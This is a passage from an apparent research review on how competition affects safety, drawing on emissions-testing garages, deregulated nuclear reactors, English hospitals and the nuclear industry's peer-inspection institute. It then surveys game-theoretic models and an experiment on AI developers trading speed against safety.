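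The researchers also compared cars that differed in how easily a mechanic could cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has finished checking itself. The rules allowed two unfinished checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes worked more often on the older ones. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a difference that is hard to explain without cheating.

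New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They could not attract customers with a low price, and 40% of them closed within a year. Competition also reduced the share of garages that were very strict. Of garages with no competitor nearby, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with one.

To enforce the rules, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led garages to pass at least 39,000 cars over four years that should have failed. They caution that they can't establish the cause definitively, because garages choose where to open.

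Competition can encourage cheating even when customers don't know about it. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that could detect when the cars were being tested and change how they ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used market share and the number of similar cars on sale to measure how much competition car makers faced. In the researchers' models, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating.

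### Reactors that lost money when they stopped

Until the late 1990s, American utilities sold nuclear power at prices that state regulators set to cover their costs. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at the market price. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the transfers, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it.

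An earlier version of her study, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), covers 103 reactors. She used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in safety at the reactors that moved into the market with the change over the same years at those that did not. This cancels out improvements that affected the whole country, such as better equipment. Her safety records came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

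After a reactor entered the market, it had 17% fewer unplanned shutdowns and power changes, 46% fewer fires, and 35% fewer formal notices and penalties for breaking safety rules. Workers' total radiation exposure fell by 25%. All of these estimates are imprecise because the events are rare, with less than one unplanned shutdown or power change per reactor per year, but an increase of more than about 6% in either the shutdowns and power changes or the notices and penalties is unlikely. The reactors also ran more of the time, which gave problems more opportunity to occur. Per unit of electricity generated, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 28%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

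Hausman attributes the improvement to the cost of outages. Running a nuclear plant cost about 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.05 cents for a fossil-fuel plant. If fossil-fuel plants set the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns a margin of 1.88 cents on each of the 24 million kilowatt-hours it produces in a day, so each idle day loses its owner about $450,000. A regulated utility could buy replacement power and pass much of the cost on to its customers. Entergy, one of the larger owners of the transferred reactors, once used the company jet to fly a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another to repair a generator.

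To test whether the new owners had instead become better at hiding problems, Hausman checked how often the NRC penalised plants for withholding information or for punishing workers who raised safety concerns. Such penalties were rare, and they were less frequent at the reactors that had entered the market.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the method and data. The effect they found was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. The dispute casts some doubt on the claim that the market made reactors safer, but Lei and Tsai did not find that the market made them more dangerous.

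No study of this kind can measure the chance of a meltdown directly. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) says her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep a dangerous reactor running and lose nothing until it failed. She also warns that the incentive to run safely may disappear at a plant that is about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

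### Hospitals that competed for patients

English public hospitals compete for patients, whose treatment brings in money, though they don't make profits for shareholders. Bloom, Propper, Seiler and Van Reenen examined whether this competition improved hospital management in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015). They interviewed managers and senior clinical staff at 100 hospital trusts in 2006 and scored each trust on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and dealing with staff who repeatedly did badly.

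Hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, where patients and staff differ from those elsewhere, so simply comparing them with more isolated hospitals would be misleading. Bloom and colleagues needed something that affected the number of hospitals without otherwise affecting how well they were run, and they used how closely fought local parliamentary seats were. The government decides which hospitals close, and closures are so unpopular that ministers avoid them where the next election will be tight. Areas with many closely fought seats therefore kept more hospitals than similar areas with safe seats.

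Bloom and colleagues estimated from this comparison that one more rival hospital raised the management score by 0.4 standard deviations and survival after emergency heart attacks by 9.7%. The method would fail if ministers favoured areas with close elections in other ways, such as with extra money. The researchers tested for hidden support of this kind and concluded that it did not explain the result.

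Earlier competition among the same hospitals had worse results. In the 1990s, hospitals could negotiate prices with the local bodies that bought treatment, and nobody published their death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that heart-attack deaths rose where competition was stronger, while waiting times, which the buyers could see, fell. By 2006 the government was bringing in fixed national prices, so a hospital could no longer win business by being cheaper. The two studies use different methods, and the later survey was done early in the reforms, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

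### Reactor operators as hostages of one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. Hausman notes that the operators realised an accident at any one plant could close them all, citing the political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

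Rees based his account on interviews and documents, so it has no effect size to compare with the others. He describes how INPO sent teams of experienced staff to each plant and graded it. INPO kept the grades from the public but shared them with the heads of the companies at an annual meeting, so the chief executive with the worst plant in the country heard his grade in front of peers whose businesses he was endangering.

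Shaming plant owners did not always make them fix problems. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little until the government intervened. In 1987 the NRC used its power to shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's directors and blamed senior management, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

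The liability rules also made operators share the cost of large accidents. As of 2010, each had to buy $375 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, every operator had to contribute about $112 million per reactor, or some $11.6 billion for all 104 reactors. The federal government was responsible for anything beyond that. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) goes too far in criticising this arrangement for leaving an operator with no financial reason to consider the particular hazards of its own plant. The scheme does not pay for damage to the plant itself, and an operator that wrecked its reactor would also lose the income from it. The pool does weaken an operator's financial reason to protect its neighbours, but because every operator must help pay for the others' large accidents, each has a reason to support an inspector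 like INPO.

### When rivalry helped and when it did harm

| Case | Could buyers judge safety? | Were prices fixed? | Did a failure stop the firm's own revenue? | Did one firm's failure hurt the others? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines (Rose) | Poorly | Until deregulation in 1978 | Partly | Partly | More accidents after low profits, mainly at smaller airlines |
| New York garages (Bennett and colleagues) | Yes, but they wanted leniency | Yes | Only if the state caught the garage | No | More leniency with more competitors |
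| Reactors in the market (Hausman) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Safety no worse and possibly better |
| English hospitals (Bloom and colleagues) | Partly | Increasingly | Partly, through lost patients | No | Better management and fewer deaths |
| INPO (Rees) | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Joint inspection and shared methods |

Fixed prices alone don't explain the results, because they applied both to the garages, where competition did harm, and to many hospital treatments, where it helped. When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else the buyer cares about. In a survey of research on airline safety, Rose recalls the argument that controlled fares had led airlines to compete on service. Heart patients and drivers of polluting cars want very different things from the professionals who examine them.

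The effect of competition on safety also depends on whether buyers can see what they are getting. Death rates were not public in the 1990s, and hospitals under competitive pressure appear to have let them rise while reducing waiting times. Passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance, although they may avoid an airline that has had a crash. Electricity is the same however carefully a plant is run, so buyers can't learn anything about the plant's safety from it. Hausman makes this point to explain why evidence from airlines may not apply to reactors.

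The reactors did well anyway because small failures immediately cost their owners money. This is probably the most useful of the four conditions, since it does not require customers to know anything about safety. It works only for failures that stop production or lead a regulator to stop it. A garage that passed a heavily polluting car lost nothing, and the more cars it passed, the more repair work it could expect in later years.

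Companies have more reason to help their competitors improve safety when one company's accident damages the whole industry than when customers simply move to a competitor. Most of the operators that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 were also regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia could teach one in Illinois how to run a reactor without losing customers. INPO continued after many of its members began to sell power in competitive markets, but its founding does not show that close rivals would set up such a body.

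AI developers resemble several of these cases. Their business customers will notice an unreliable model, much as hospital patients may notice bad care. Some customers also want fewer safeguards and can switch to a laxer developer, as New York's drivers did. A disaster caused by one lab could bring strict regulation on all of them, as the reactor operators feared, but labs that share their methods help direct competitors. Whether a dangerous model costs its developer any revenue depends on whether somebody can make the developer withdraw it.

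### Learning from rivals

Barnett and Hansen (1996) used the name "Red Queen" for a process in which competition makes organisations learn. A company that is losing ground looks for improvements, and any it finds make it a stronger competitor. Its rivals then have to look for improvements of their own, which puts the first company under pressure again. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

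This can make a whole industry more capable, but Barnett and Hansen did not think it always would. Organisations learn what works against their current rivals and may keep doing it after conditions change. In the histories of Illinois banks, they found that banks with recent experience of competition were less likely to fail, while competition in the distant past had the opposite effect.

Evidence from hospitals fits the view that competition can improve management. Managers who risked losing patients to a nearby hospital had better systems for tracking performance, although a single survey can't show whether they copied one another or developed these systems independently.

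When New York replaced its tailpipe emissions test with a computer-based one that was harder to fake, mechanics found ways to fake it too, such as clearing fault codes or plugging the machine into a clean car of the same model. The effect of competition on leniency grew up to about the sixth nearby garage. New entrants led in this leniency, so established garages had some reason to think they had to match it.

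Red Queen competition describes the reactors poorly. Hausman found that the reactors that had entered the market improved over time relative to the others, which looks like learning. But a reactor with running costs of about two cents will sell its power whether or not the reactor in the next state is well run. Its owner was responding to the market price and did not need to outdo another nuclear plant. In terms of Dafoe's definition of competitive pressure, a little more effort earned the owner more money without much changing its position against rivals. INPO spread good practice by having operators teach each other, with hardly any competition. Rose's study doesn't measure how many rivals an airline faced, so it can't test the idea.

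### Slack

Organisational slack is the money, people and time an organisation has beyond what it needs for its current output. Cyert and March introduced the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). An organisation accumulates slack in good years, often without intending to, and can use it up in bad years instead of cutting something essential. A safety team with time to investigate an odd result that nobody has asked about is a form of slack, and an executive looking for savings may see it as waste. If competition reduces profits, it could therefore gradually weaken safety even when nobody decides to take more risks.

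Rose's study of airlines is the best evidence that a lack of financial slack weakens safety. Low margins preceded accidents, and the link was weaker or absent at the largest airlines, which probably had larger reserves. In New York, competition increased leniency most at new garages, which had few loyal customers to rely on if they lost one by failing a car. Established garages also became more lenient, though, so a lack of slack can't be the only cause.

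Slack did not predict safety at the reactors and hospitals. Regulated utilities had more slack than companies that sold power at market prices, because they could pass many of their costs on to customers, but their reactors were no safer. Hospitals with no other hospitals nearby were under less pressure and had worse management. Spare resources protect people only if somebody wants to spend them on safety, and a manager with no competitors can use them to avoid hard work instead. The founding utilities probably found it easier to pay for INPO because they could recover the cost from their customers, but they had much the same slack before Three Mile Island and had failed to build anything like it.

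Madsen found that airlines far below their profit goal were safer than those close to it, which fits poorly with the simple version of the theory. A second idea from Cyert and March fits better. They thought managers compare results with a target, usually based on past performance, and look for new ways of doing things when they fall short. A large shortfall may lead an airline to re-examine everything, including its safety, while a small one is more likely to lead to small cost cuts that nobody thinks of as dangerous.

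### Drift towards the boundary

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how small savings can add up to an accident. He pictured the people in an organisation as moving within a space with three boundaries. The boundaries are the points at which the organisation goes bankrupt, the work becomes more than the staff can bear, and operations stop being safe.

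Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by asking for more output at lower cost, and workers try to avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. People are aware of their budget and workload every day, but they often can't see that limit until they have crossed it. Hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so when someone skips one check, another usually catches the problem. Over time the shortcut becomes the normal way of working. When an accident happens, the last person to make a mistake gets the blame, although many others had already used up the safety margin.

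The airlines near their profit targets could be an example, since cost pressure there would lead to modest savings with no visible effect, but Peach Bottom is a clearer one. Operators slept through shifts at a nuclear reactor, and this probably came to seem normal only after many nights without incident. INPO's inspectors could recognise the problem because they had seen other plants and had no part in Peach Bottom's habits. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundary visible to the people working near it, and outside inspection is one way to do that.

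The garages did not drift in Rasmussen's sense, because a mechanic who plugs the testing machine into a different car knows that he is cheating, and no accident will later reveal a mistake to him. The hospitals have less room for drift than an industry where disasters are decades apart, because emergency heart patients die or survive within weeks, and there are enough of them for managers to notice a decline in survival if they look for one.

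Rasmussen's idea of drift predicts trouble at the reactors. The new owners wanted more output and got much of it by shortening refuelling outages, which left less time for maintenance while the plant was stopped. Generation rose by about 10 percentage points. Neither Hausman nor Lei and Tsai found that unplanned shutdowns became more frequent, which counts against Rasmussen to some extent. But a shutdown often means that a layer of protection has worked, so a reactor could lose some of those layers for years without any increase in the shutdowns that economists count.

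## Models and an experiment on speed and safety in an AI race

Hausman could compare about a hundred reactors over many years. Nobody can do the same for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and the worst disasters people fear from AI haven't happened. Economists have therefore turned to models, in which they assume what each developer wants and work out what it would do. A model shows which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but it can't show how much safety work the labs do.

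### A contest between speed and safety

A simple contest, invented here for illustration, shows the reasoning that most of the published models share. Each of *n* developers puts a share *x* of its effort into speed and the rest, 1 − *x*, into safety. A developer's chance of winning is proportional to its own *x*. The winner collects the prize with probability 1 − *x*, and otherwise its system fails and it gets nothing. A developer that put all its effort into speed would have the best chance of winning, but its system would be certain to fail.

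Suppose all the developers have the same *x* and one of them adds a little speed. For each unit it adds, its chance of winning grows by the proportion (*n* − 1)/(*nx*), while its chance of collecting the prize shrinks by the proportion 1/(1 − *x*). It stops adding speed when the two are equal:

(*n* − 1)/(*nx*) = 1/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1).

At that point, called a Nash equilibrium, no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. With two developers, each puts 1/3 of its effort into speed and 2/3 into safety. With five, the safety share falls to 5/9, so the winner's system fails 44% of the time instead of 33%.

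The developers themselves lose by this. When there are two, each wins half the time and collects the prize in two-thirds of its wins, so each can expect a third of the prize. If both cut their speed to almost nothing, each would still win half the time and would nearly always collect the prize when it won. Neither can get this result by slowing down alone, because a rival that was even slightly less careful would almost always win.

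So far, the winner loses only its prize if there is a failure. If every developer, including the winner, also loses as much as the prize is worth, the safety share rises to 4/5 with two developers and 5/7 with five, so adding competitors still lowers it.

In the contest so far, safety work has also done nothing to help a developer win. Suppose instead that a unit of safety effort counts *b* times as much towards winning as a unit of speed, perhaps because customers prefer a reliable model. With two developers and no shared loss, the equilibrium share spent on speed becomes *x* = (1 − 3*b*)/(3 − 3*b*). A *b* of 0.2 cuts it from 1/3 to 1/6, and a *b* of 1/3 or more cuts it to zero.

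| Share of effort that goes into safety | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| A failure costs the winner its prize | 67% | 56% |
| A failure also costs every developer the value of the prize | 80% | 71% |
| No shared loss, *b* = 0.2 | 83% | 69% |
| No shared loss, *b* = 1/3 | 100% | 83% |

Competition can support safety work even when it is less useful than speed. The value of *b* can also be negative, as it was for New York's garages, where strictness drove customers away. With *b* at −0.2, two developers would each put 44% of their effort into speed instead of 33%. Much of the disagreement between the erosion and building hypotheses is about the size of *b*, and the models that follow mostly set it to zero or below.

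### Skill, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016, presents an early model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

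A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and it values winning over losing at *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity. But the cut also adds the same amount of risk in the one case out of *n*, the number of teams, where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

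The three columns below apply the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with *µ* = 2.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

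Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its own strength chooses a moderate level of safety, but one that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity *e*. With full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.1 takes so few precautions that its project fails nine times in ten, while a team with a lead of 1 or more takes every precaution. Close races are therefore more dangerous in this model, as Dafoe's definition of competitive pressure would suggest.

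Adding teams makes the race slightly safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. This is because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

### Resources and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In this University of Chicago model, a smaller share of resources goes to safety when there are more firms, even if the industry's total resources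 stay the same.

In the model, when the number of firms rises above a critical level, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI, allowing for the chance of catastrophe, turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

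A made-up case shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 4 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, while letting a rival win is worth −0.4 × 10 = −4. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but no firm can choose that on its own.

More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic when the number of firms is below the critical number, and raises that chance when the number is above it. A likely reason is that a firm with few rivals expects to profit from AGI and spends part of any new resources on safety to protect that profit, while a firm in a crowded race mainly wants to avoid losing to somebody else.

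In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources improve safety only when there are few competitors, which qualifies the suggestion from Rose's study of airlines that slack helps safety. In a concentrated industry, limits on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous when it arrives, though they would also delay it. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A public project that puts safety first could also help, according to the paper, because private firms might respond by slowing down.

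*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that developers will race however large the catastrophe would be. The winner and the loser would both suffer it, so it cancels out when a developer compares moving first with coming second. In the invented contest, by contrast, two developers would put 96% of their effort into safety if each stood to lose ten times the value of the prize in a failure. A developer there can lower the chance of disaster by being more careful itself, and a shared danger restrains only developers who think their own caution makes a difference.

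### Firms that can respond to each other

In the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues, everyone decides once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead let two firms change their speed at any moment after seeing what the other has done. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.

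The level of safety, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below this level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger stays the same or rises as capability moves further ahead of safety. Firms that advance together at exactly the rate *g* are "pacing", which Amodei and others have urged.

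A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. The rising danger is hard to compare with profit growth, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as the rising danger does.

Two firms that race instead of pacing move ahead faster by 1 − *g*, and each unit of joint progress raises profits at the rate *α* − *β*. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth of their profits but exposes them to the effective hazard. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing can't last, because the firms would rather race even if they decided together, so neither wants an agreement to pace. The public might want one, but the only losses in the model are the firms' lost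 profits.

A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, is the growth a leading firm gives up if it slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing. When the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival races, so it can't be an equilibrium for both firms to always race. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

One of the paper's examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 1/2, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The hazard lies between the two cutoffs, which are 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 and 1/2 × 2 = 1. If two firms start level with safety and pace forever, each earns 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times its initial profit rate. If they race, each earns 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 times that rate, so both prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 times its initial profit rate if it slows down while its rival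 keeps racing and then has to race again when the rival catches up. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do afterwards.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. With a constant hazard of 0.6 and the same values of *α* and *β*, racing is the only equilibrium when *g* is 0.2, racing and pacing are both equilibria when it is 0.5, and pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not when it is 0.8. In this model, safety research therefore reduces both the danger at any given level of capability and what a firm gives up by waiting.

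Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal models earn money and create danger but become visible only after a delay *L*. A firm can race in secret and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is possible under their formula only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 of the time in which a racing firm gains one unit of capability. Pacing is possible with any delay above the upper cutoff, while even a short delay rules it out below the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting embedded assessors report on their internal progress.

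This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found information dangerous. In their model, a team that learns how close its rival is can only respond by cutting safety, because each team moves only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, but only if they see the change quickly. AI labs resemble these firms more, since they release models every few months and watch one another closely. That makes the case for openness about capabilities fairly strong, provided that the labs would respond to what they see and aren't so close to the finish that the next move is the last.

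### How much of the speed the contest explains

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to measure how much impatience, the hazard externality and the contest itself each contribute to the labs' speed. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

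Labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab's odds of winning it improve with every month of lead over the others. In the baseline case, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The benchmark for comparison is a common rule under which all the labs use the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

| | Research share of computing power | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
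|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, where speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the differences through a "hurdle", which is how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. With *N* labs, the hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (0.5).

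Under a common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is enough to make up for the labs' impatience. When three labs decide separately, each counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the threshold by 0.50 points. The contest between them raises it by another 7.5 points. Racing labs therefore refuse any delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 8.3 points a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

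By that measure the contest accounts for 94% of the excess. Its share of the catastrophe risk is less certain, because the causes reinforce each other. Making the prize independent of speed cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the labs first had to count all the danger from their own research, the probability would fall to 33%, and the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. The average of these two shares is 65%. If racing carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average would be 44%.

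These figures describe a scenario, as Gan says, and aren't estimates for any real lab. The 18 months and the 75% come from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and chooses *κ* so that the model produces that share. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are therefore whatever the other causes leave unexplained. The calculation supports the conditional claim that if labs would race this fast despite so much danger, impatience and the externality together couldn't explain it. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* fits the assumed research share.

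The effect of adding labs also depends on the table's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given research share does not change with the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, although total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one lab setting an example. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would have without it, which is three times with three labs and eight times with four. In the baseline case, the prize is exactly at this threshold, so slowing slightly has no effect on rivals. A larger slowdown does slow them, but only partly.

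If labs published every discovery immediately, there would be no contest in this model, because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so each lab would bear all the danger its research added and would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan admits that real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### An experiment with 338 players

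These models assume that people respond to incentives much as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each played the part of a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

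Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback, which could make a player who won or tied lose everything earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

The prize was so large that a single Unsafe choice could be tempting. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 9 + 50 = 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and earns 110.4 points with a 10% risk of losing them, for an average of about 99.

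The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported none of them. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitude to risk, measured in a separate task with gambles, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices made from the second round on.

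The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

Falling behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was one step behind had about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than one who was level, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. It takes two rounds in which one player chooses Unsafe and the other Safe to open a one-step gap. The estimate is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113).

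The effect also reverses among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The coefficients imply that, in this group, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Its data are fairly good evidence that people respond to an unsafe rival by choosing Unsafe themselves, but only weak evidence that being behind makes them reckless.

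Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to adopt strategies that earn more. When the risk is low, the best strategy is to always choose Unsafe. At medium risk, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move, and at high risk, it is to start with Safe and then copy. The model fitted the players' choices best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

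Every pair in the experiment faced the same level of competition, so the results can't show how more or less of it would have changed the players' behaviour. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas many of the harms from AI would fall on outsiders. The players were ordinary people online, 44% of them South African, who played for a few minutes and had no staff, regulators or reputation to consider. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a lab's management would behave. It does suggest that a lab that sees a competitor drop a safeguard may be more likely to do the same than a lab that has only dropped on a leaderboard.

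### Safety as a running cost

Competition weakens safety in most of these models partly because their builders assume that safety slows a developer down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make speed and safety share one budget. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which studies a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits, also treats higher safety standards as slowing development. This assumption fits a month of extra tests before a release better than safety work that customers value.

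These models also leave out time. In most of them, a developer buys safety for one race and has nothing left afterwards. But a lab can use the same evaluation team, testing tools and incident procedures on its next model, much as Britain kept its excise officers when each war ended. If rivalry makes labs build this kind of lasting capacity, a model that leaves it out can't capture the effect.

Fudenberg and Koh let safety accumulate, but at the same rate whatever the firms do. Gan's model comes closer to representing lasting safety capacity, because safety research builds up a stock of knowledge. A year of research using 5% of a lab's computing power cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. But Gan fixes the share at 5%, so the labs can't change how much they invest in safety in response to competition.

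In Gan's model, labs use part of any improvement in safety to go faster. If a rule made every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would increase their research share from 50% to 75%. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the probability would fall to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once the labs sped up.

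Suppose now that each of the two developers in the invented contest can choose to build safety capacity beforehand, by paying for tools and trained staff that halve its chance of failure at any given speed, from *x* to *x*/2. If only one does so, it raises the share of its effort that goes to speed from 33% to 57% and wins 60% of the time. Its expected share of the prize, before subtracting what it paid for the capacity, rises from 33% to 43%, while its rival's falls to 25%.

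The rival now has good reason to build the same capacity. If building it costs less than about 8% of the prize, each developer gains by building it, whatever the other does, so both build. Both then put two thirds of their effort into speed, and the winner's system fails one time in three, as before. They have used all of their new safety capacity to go faster. This is a Red Queen race of the kind Barnett and Hansen described, and it supports the building hypothesis even though safety does not improve.

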